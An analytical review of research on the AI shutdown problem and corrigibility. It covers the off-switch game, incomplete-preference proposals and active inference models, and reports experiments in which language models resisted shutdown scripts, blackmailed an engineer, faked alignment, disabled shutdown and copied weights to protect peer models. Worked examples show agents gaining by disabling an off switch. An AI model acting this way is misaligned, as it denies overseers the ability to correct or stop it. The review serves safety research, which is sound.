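Designers could make an agent treat a person's decision to switch it off as information, instead of giving it a preference about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot can take an action it is considering without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

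Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to a human. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 1.0 on average, because the human allows the action when it is worth +2 and prevents it when it is worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

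The advantage of waiting depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5*e*, so the advantage disappears when the human is wrong a third of the time. A robot that is certain the action is worth +2 will act without permission even if the human is wrong only 10% of the time, because waiting is then worth 1.8. Acting without permission can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

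A robot also becomes less willing to defer as it learns. If it believes there is a 90% chance that an action is good, it will defer only if the human is wrong less than about 5% of the time. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

#### When the robot's model is wrong

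Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right thing. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and investigate. But it would resist being switched off, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is what matters. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably.

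Another limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out is that the robot in their game can learn about the action only from the human. If the robot could run a perfect test of its own and the human were wrong 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.85, while disabling the switch, running the test and then deciding would be worth 1.0.

The human and the robot may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might know that an action is safe but have no way of showing this to the human, who would sensibly block the action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of this game. The paper's definitions include a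 test for whether the switch still works, and an indifferent agent would have no reason to care whether it does.

#### An active inference version

An active inference agent could treat the value of its action as a hidden state and the human's decision as evidence about it. Exponentiating and rescaling the rewards of +2, 0 and −1 gives preferences of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Waiting for a perfect human is then better than acting at once by 0.5 nats, which matches the original advantage of 0.5 units of utility.

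Curiosity can weaken this result too. If the agent acts at once, it will see how the action turns out, but if a fallible human switches it off, it won't learn whether the human was right. An agent that values this information will stop deferring once the human is wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 33% without curiosity. If the agent couldn't see the results of its actions, curiosity would instead make it more willing to defer, because the human's decision would be its only source of information.

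### No preference about how long to run

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. The reason is similar to the one Soares and colleagues found. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. Under the usual assumptions, if the long run becomes slightly better, the agent will prefer it and may resist shutdown, and if the short run becomes slightly better, the agent may seek shutdown. The paper adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

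One usual assumption is that preferences are complete, which roughly means that a small improvement to either of two options breaks a tie between them. People's preferences don't always work like this. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Thornley (2025, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences of this sort about their own futures. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. An agent that satisfies POST can prefer an hour-long life in which it delivers five parcels to an hour-long life in which it delivers three. But it has no preference between any hour-long life and any day-long life, however good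 or bad they are.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length of life. We can write the value of a plan π for such an agent roughly as

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{l} w_l\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi, l]$$

Here *l* is the length of the agent's life and *U* is its utility. The weights *w<sub>l</sub>* are the same for every plan, so the agent can't gain by making a long life more likely.

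Suppose an agent delivers one parcel per step and runs for either one step or five. There is a 50% chance that its operators will stop it after the first step. The agent could reduce this chance to 1% by spending the first step disabling the off switch instead of delivering a parcel. An ordinary agent would disable the switch, because it expects to deliver 3.96 parcels if it does and 3 if it doesn't. A neutral agent that gives each length a weight of one half would leave the switch alone. It values leaving the switch alone at 3 parcels and disabling it at only 2, the average of no parcels in a short life and four in a long one.

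#### Why a summed score doesn't satisfy POST

An active inference agent normally gives each plan a single number, its expected free energy summed over time. The agent can therefore compare any two plans, even ones of different lengths, and a small improvement to one of two tied plans breaks the tie. Such numbers can't represent the ice cream preferences, because the numbers for plain mint and mint with chocolate chips would both have to equal the number for pistachio while differing from each other.

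Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between two options. An active inference agent that uses a softmax function picks every plan with some probability, so by this definition it would have no preferences. But its choices still depend on how it scores the plans. Improving a long plan makes the agent more likely to choose it over a given short plan, so the agent isn't neutral about length.

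A designer could probably fix this by scoring plans as a neutral agent does, averaging their expected free energy over possible lengths with fixed weights. In an ordinary active inference agent, each extra step can add a penalty, which may encourage the agent to stop early if nothing counts after the end. Fixed weights would also prevent a constant penalty per step from affecting the choice, because it would add the same amount to every plan.

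#### Training and cost

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose lives of the same length. The agents can't see or remember which lengths they chose before, so their best strategy is to choose a length at random. The method has worked well in simple agents. Thornley argues that a condition this simple should be easier to instil than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them.

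*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. It describes an agent that collects coins in a small grid and can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins it would gain by living longer. The paper compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, but ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

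Giving up the benefit of extending a life is a real loss, but designers may find it hard to keep that benefit without also giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown. They could limit the loss by having people decide how long the agent runs.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. It requires that the AI always have an option it prefers to blocking a shutdown the person wants or causing one the person doesn't want. This suggests that designers might combine incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

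### Whether agents would resist in the first place

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions whether these designs are needed. It considers only cases in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that nobody has yet shown that making agents shut down in those cases would be difficult.

Part of the paper's argument concerns instrumental convergence. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but shutting down could better serve another, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. To conclude that the agent would resist shutdown, we would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them.

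The paper makes a similar objection to a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who concluded that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats and garden snakes could easily steal an albino snake, because it had never encountered one. The objection seems right, since current AI systems generalise much better than this, but it doesn't show that they will generalise correctly about shutdown.

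The paper's reply to Thornley's 2024 theorem is less convincing. It gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because it prefers not to eat it once its owner has asked. An AI might similarly prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request would also be evidence that something was wrong, which would give the AI another reason to comply.

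This explains why an agent might obey a shutdown request, but not why it would let people make one. A dog that always drops food when told to may still learn to eat where its owner can't see. Likewise, an active inference agent whose preferences reverse after a request may have no reason to let the request reach it. One possible reply is that an agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't prevent them from expressing those wishes.

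*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that caring about people may not be enough to make an AI accept being overridden. Suppose an AI aims to maximise the total welfare of a million people, and ten of them can override it. Even if manipulating those ten destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.001%. The AI might expect to increase total welfare by more than that by preventing interruptions to its work. The argument assumes that the AI adds up everyone's welfare, that the manipulation harms only the overseers, and that the AI is sure it has nothing to learn from being overruled.

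The last assumption may be false for many agents. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal can prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game, and that people disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. The argument also does not cover agents with incomplete preferences like those Thornley proposes, because it assumes that a single number can represent the value of each outcome.

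### Whether acceptance lasts

An agent that accepts shutdown today may not do so after it has learned more or modified itself. In the off-switch game, the robot defers less as it becomes more certain about what people want. An agent with incomplete preferences might complete them to avoid a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, so it needn't change its preferences.

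Buteau (2026), in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, argues that an active inference agent has a built-in reason not to modify itself drastically. The agent treats its own model as part of the world that it can change, and uses expected free energy to evaluate a change as it would any other action. It has reason to avoid changing how it perceives the world because it can't easily predict what its modified self would observe, and to avoid changing its preferences because its modified self would pursue outcomes that it doesn't currently want.

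Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.9 for being off after a shutdown request, and considers reducing this to 0.1. It predicts that its modified self would probably ignore a request. By its current preferences, ignoring a request is much worse than complying, so the agent has a strong reason to keep those preferences.

Buteau tested the theory on small simulated agents with between 3 and 12 hidden states. Changes to preferences carried by far the largest foreseen risk. The simulations measured the risk that an agent would foresee, but not whether an agent choosing between modifications would avoid the high-risk ones.

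The same cost can also protect bad preferences. If the agent starts with a preference of 0.9 for working after a request, it has an equally strong reason to resist a designer who wants to reverse that preference. Buteau acknowledges that the cost is symmetric and that a misaligned agent has to be corrected from outside its own objective. Goldstein and Robinson similarly acknowledge that shutdown-seeking AIs may resist attempts to remove their shutdown goal, because they would then be less likely to shut down.

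An agent could accept shutdown but resist changes to its preferences. Its designers could then switch it off, modify it and restart it. But this might fail if the agent expected the modification and cared about what its modified self would do, since it would then have a reason to resist the shutdown.

Buteau's cost may also fail to stop some dangerous changes. An indifferent agent scores preventing a request the same as complying with one. If its preferences drifted slightly in favour of prevention, the change would count as almost no loss under its original preferences.

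Gradual drift may also have a lower total cost than sudden change. Buteau's minimum cost grows with the square of the size of a change, so a change one-tenth as large can cost as little as one-hundredth as much. If an agent judged each of ten small changes by the preferences it had at the time, the total could be a tenth of the cost of making the whole change at once. Buteau expects drift to be slow enough for people to notice, but that would help only if they were monitoring the agent and could still correct it.

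The protection is weakest in an agent that expects to fail, because a drastic change might bring it closer to what it wants. Buteau calls such an agent "desperate". In the simulations, desperation reduced the foreseen penalty for modification by a factor of 100 to 400. Buteau considers this appropriate for an agent that shares its stakeholders' goals, because they would be in the same crisis. But an agent might become desperate because its operators were about to switch it off before it had finished its work. Unless it already accepted shutdown, it would then have less reason to leave its other preferences unchanged.

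## Changing what an agent counts as itself

An agent that accepts shutdown may stop accepting it as its preferences drift. Some researchers have looked at a deeper change, to what the agent counts as itself. If an agent's self included its operators, or if it had no self to protect, losing one running program might not matter much to it.

### A self wider than one body

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that life is basically a tendency towards movement and variety, measured as entropy, and that the essence of agency is not a drive to preserve a narrow self. On this view, a particular organism is a set of constraints that gives the tendency a temporary form. The constraints explain why an animal avoids pain and death, but the underlying tendency isn't directed at preserving that animal's form. A creature that gives up its form therefore frees the will to live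 from "addiction" to one local version of itself, rather than renouncing that will. Like Levin, Kiefer associates preserving a local structure at all costs with cancer.

Kiefer's simplest example of life in this sense is a fire, which doesn't resist being put out but burns whatever it reaches. Similarly, an agent that ultimately serves free movement in general would care little about its own end or that of its operators. The account leaves out the more specific preferences a machine needs to both stop when asked and protect people.

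Kiefer partly concedes this. On this account, plankton are "deeply aligned with human beings". Kiefer doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the account aims to explain what makes a system capable of having values at all. Agreement on particular values also depends on having a similar scale of agency, culture and history of learning. This is a fair defence of a theory of agency, but the theory doesn't settle whether a machine should let people switch it off, because that is a question about particular values.

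The theory also excludes most present-day machines. Kiefer thinks that software on an ordinary computer has no real motivation, because the hardware has to suppress the random fluctuations that living things use. Only a "mortal" machine, whose thinking is inseparable from its physics, could have values. So the machines that could give up their form in Kiefer's sense are also the most likely to be destroyed by a power cut.

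Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, also describes living things as selves made of smaller parts, but wants machines to protect themselves more. Sims defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance, which doesn't require beliefs or self-awareness. Sims considers it the foundation of biological intelligence, and thinks a robot lacks something basic if it can recognise threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. Sims also takes up Man and Damasio's question of whether an agent that follows orders to the point of endangering itself deserves to be called intelligent, which applies to any machine meant to obey a shutdown order.

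Sims lists three conditions for self-concern, one of which may help determine how far a self extends. This condition is that the parts of a system must share a degree of common fate, meaning they support one another over different timescales. A body's cells meet it because they mostly live and die together. A machine and its operators may not, since the operators can usually carry on without the machine. If the machine relied on its operators for electricity and repairs, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them switch it off.

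### Giving weight to another agent

Designers can get some of the effect of a wider self without deciding where the self ends. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, an agent scores an action by combining its own expected free energy with another agent's:

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

The weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only itself, to 1, for one that considers only the other. Lower scores are better.

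For the three-step machine that preferred working, stopping at once was 6.6 nats worse than carrying on. Suppose that stopping would also improve somebody else's expected free energy by 10 nats. Stopping then has the better combined score if

$$(1-\lambda)\times 6.6 < \lambda\times 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda > \frac{6.6}{16.6} \approx 0.40$$

The odds are 5.5 to 1 in favour of stopping at a weight of 0.5, and 5.1 to 1 against at 0.3. The machine can therefore accept a loss for someone else's sake while still giving itself more weight.

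The threshold depends on how the machine models the other person's preferences. If it models an operator as having a preference of 0.9 for the machine being off and 0.1 for it being on, stopping is worth 6.6 nats to the operator over three steps, so the weight has to exceed 0.5. If the modeled preferences are instead 0.999 and 0.001, stopping is worth 20.7 nats and a weight of 0.24 is enough. A machine like this would defer more readily to people with extreme preferences, or to people who could convince it that they had them.

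The paper's own simulations use points in a game instead of nats. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When both agents had a weight of 0.3, they both cooperated in about 20% of rounds. This rose to 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

Understanding the other agent was not enough to produce cooperation. Two agents that learned to predict each other but gave each other no weight never both cooperated. A machine could similarly predict its operators very accurately and use its predictions only to outmaneuver them.

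Concern for others also made an agent easy to exploit. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a purely selfish partner and ended up about 5 points a round behind it. It could learn what its partner was like, but its weight was fixed, so it could not withdraw its concern. A machine that gave the same weight to everyone it dealt with might let a thief switch it off as readily as it would let its owner.

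The paper also tests an agent that gives its own payoff a weight of −0.4 and its partner's a weight of 0.6. Two such agents cooperated in every round. But with those weights, the three-step machine would have a reason to hasten its own shutdown even if stopping helped nobody, because its own loss of 6.6 nats would count as a gain of 2.64. The odds would be 14 to 1 in favour of stopping.

A machine that puts positive weight on its operators' expected free energy can still manipulate them. It can improve that quantity by stopping when they want it to stop, or by persuading them to want it running. If persuasion is easy, it will often score better than stopping, because it also satisfies the machine's own preferences.

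### Whom a wider self includes

Training can change what a language model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught separate versions of five open-weight models to say that they were their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what it was and what would end it. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

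They then asked the models to approve or reject various changes. Every version became more likely to reject the change that would end whatever it identified with. The largest rise, 52 percentage points, was among models that identified with their running process. The researchers also asked each model whether they could shut it down, delete its copy of the weights and give its work to a substitute, which was either identical to the model or from an unrelated series.

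| What the model identifies with | Rise in rejecting changes that end it (percentage points) | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 45 | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 27 | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 | 95% | 52% |

The models with wider selves were more willing to be replaced by a copy. But models that identified with their weights or their family were much less willing to be replaced by something different, which is what operators usually want when they withdraw a faulty model. Models that identified with their family also became 27 points more likely to reject retiring the family, and 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else. Hao and Ho conclude that a new self-concept changes what a model resists without making it more resistant overall.

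Models trained to identify with their weights also approved of making an extra copy of themselves 53% of the time, compared with 15% for models without the training. When models with wider selves, such as these, controlled a successor, they tended to build it as their own continuation. All these results come from the models' choices in written scenarios, so they may not predict what a model would do if it could really prevent a deletion.

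Exploding ants show this pattern. A worker readily gives up its life, but this makes the colony harder to destroy. A machine that would die for its model family might similarly be easy to switch off on its own but hard to retire along with the rest of the family.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence about loyalty between machines. It tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had information only about its past interactions with another model, and no instruction to protect it. All eight still took steps to preserve themselves or the other model, including introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to be aligned and copying weights elsewhere. They protected the other model at rates of up to 99%. Protection was more common when that model had been cooperative, but it also occurred when they identified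 it as uncooperative.

The models also protected themselves more when another model was present. If loyalty to the group replaced self-protection, we would expect less self-protection in that case. Loyalty to other machines would help operators only if the group as a whole accepted being switched off, so operators would still have to find a way to make the group accept it.

A self that included people would be better, but designers would have to decide which people. A machine that identified with the company that built it might obey the company's engineers but resist a regulator who ordered them to shut it down. One that identified with all of humanity might override both the engineers and the regulator if it thought they were making a mistake.

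### A machine with something to lose

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that machines will care about others if they are vulnerable and mortal themselves. They propose two conditions. The first is that the agent is part of its environment, so that events can damage its senses, its limbs or the way it makes decisions. The second is that, unless it spends energy to stay away, the agent drifts towards a terminal state that it can never leave.

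An agent that won't last forever has a reason to do some things now rather than later. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this is how things come to matter to it. They suggest that it may then start to care for others, expanding what it counts as itself to include those it helps, so that its striving can continue after its death. It might also reuse its model of its own body to understand what another body needs.

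The worry is that a machine with something to lose will try to keep it. Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves expect such an agent to minimise the chance of reaching a terminal state. They also expect it to seek empowerment, or control over its future, because this helps it meet later needs.

An off switch that someone else controls reduces an agent's empowerment. Suppose the agent can reliably bring about any of four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off whatever it does, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. Disabling the switch would restore the other bit.

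Care for others might outweigh this incentive, but mortality alone doesn't guarantee care. Owls eat mice even though both are vulnerable and mortal. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that empowerment can be a zero-sum resource. An agent that forces another to serve it gains control that the other loses.

Mortal machines might tolerate temporary shutdowns. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that an animal has to accept losing control for a while when it sleeps, because it needs sleep to survive. For the same reason, a machine might accept being switched off overnight for repairs if it trusted its operators to restart it. But it would have the strongest reason to resist a permanent shutdown, which operators might need if the machine were dangerous.

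The proposal is a research plan with no experimental results yet. A useful test would place such an agent in a simulation where its permanent shutdown would save others, and compare it with an equally capable agent that couldn't die. If vulnerability produces enough care, the mortal agent should accept shutdown more often despite having more to lose.

### An agent with no stake in continuing

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes giving a machine nothing to lose. Suppose that two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, differ only in whether the machine is running. The machine is existentially indifferent if

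$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

Here *U* is the value the machine places on a state, and *G* measures how far the state achieves the machine's goal (*G* is not expected free energy in this formula). The machine therefore values its own existence only as far as it contributes to that goal.

Mao bases this on the structure of the suicidal state of mind, without the suffering that causes it. The machine would not treat its own future as something to secure, and it would have only a thin model of itself. Mao doesn't want the machine to try to end its own existence, since that would also be a preference about whether it exists.

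Mao says that a machine that places no value on continuing lacks, "by construction," a self-interested motive for resisting shutdown. Mao cites experiments in which some language models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and argues that this machine would not have that motive for blackmail.

The parcel-delivering agent meets Mao's definition exactly, because its preferences concern only whether the parcel arrives. Yet before delivery, the odds against its stopping were still 729 to 1. The definition compares states that are otherwise identical, but the agent has a reason to continue because continuing changes what else happens.

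Mao recognises this, and gives one example in which an indifferent machine whose goal is to preserve knowledge may resist an unjustified shutdown because it would hinder that goal. For such cases, Mao proposes a further constraint that prevents the machine from treating its own existence as a means to anything.

However, the same reasons can return under other names. Mao points out that a capable machine could reason about "task continuity" or "resource availability" without mentioning its own existence. An active inference agent might not even need to do that. Suppose an agent's model has no state for being off, and the agent doesn't know that a certain cable leads to its off switch. It has learned only that parcels arrive 99% of the time if it cuts the cable and 50% of the time if it doesn't. With preferences of 0.9 for a delivered parcel and 0.1 for an undelivered one, expected utility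 favours cutting the cable at odds of 2.9 to 1.

Mao suggests that designers could exclude anything that varies with whether the machine is running, whatever it is called. But parcel deliveries also vary with whether the machine is running, so this exclusion could stop the agent from planning any deliveries. Mao calls the problem open and notes that other proposals for controllable machines face a similar gap.

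Two other measures in the proposal would change the agent's incentives. The first rewards the agent separately for each episode of work, so that it gains nothing from being present in later ones, though it would still have a reason to finish its current task. The second rewards it for making itself replaceable and for supporting its shutdown. This could work, but the agent would then prefer to be replaced instead of being indifferent, so it might have a reason to provoke its own replacement.

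Mao's evidence so far is about language. Mao scored 600 pieces of text from six versions of language models and found that the models could write about their own end in a detached way. Further training on 500 examples made this detached language more common. The 300 texts from Claude models contained no measurable self-protective language, but Mao had prompted the models to adopt a detached outlook. Mao also warns that a machine might learn to sound calm about being replaced while still preferring to continue. The scores can't distinguish such a machine from one that is indifferent to being replaced.

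### How language models respond to shutdown

Researchers have tested whether language models act to prevent shutdown. Nobody built these models as active inference agents, so their behaviour is at most indirect evidence about what such an agent would do.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the most comprehensive of these tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

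Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and found that the model was trying to finish what it saw as its main task. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting.

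A critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's work replied that this doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a model that stays on to finish its task is reasoning as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, even if it gives a clear instruction priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda responded that a goal from the prompt is easier to control than one a model carries between situations.

Both sides could be right about this test. Before delivery, the agent that delivers parcels is exactly as unlikely to stop as the agent that prefers working for its own sake. An observer could tell them apart only by interrupting them after delivery.

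Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar comparison by asking the models to shut down only after they had finished their task. The models complied every time. This suggests that persistence at the task explains most of the resistance in this test, though the models might also have a weak drive to keep running that an instruction can override.

Other tests are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models access to compromising information about an engineer who was about to shut them down. Mao reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs in one version. In another version, the models had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same aims, yet most still used blackmail. The researchers couldn't determine whether the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the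 scenario.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead people to lose control of AI in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They based this rating on two studies, one by Lynch and colleagues, and both used artificial crises. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the models might have been protecting themselves, playing a role or following instructions.

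Their review covers models available up to mid-2025. The work on peer preservation tested newer models and found that these protected other models against their users' instructions. Persistence at an assigned task doesn't easily explain that behavior. But a model might learn to protect its peers by imitating human loyalty, without any drive to preserve itself.
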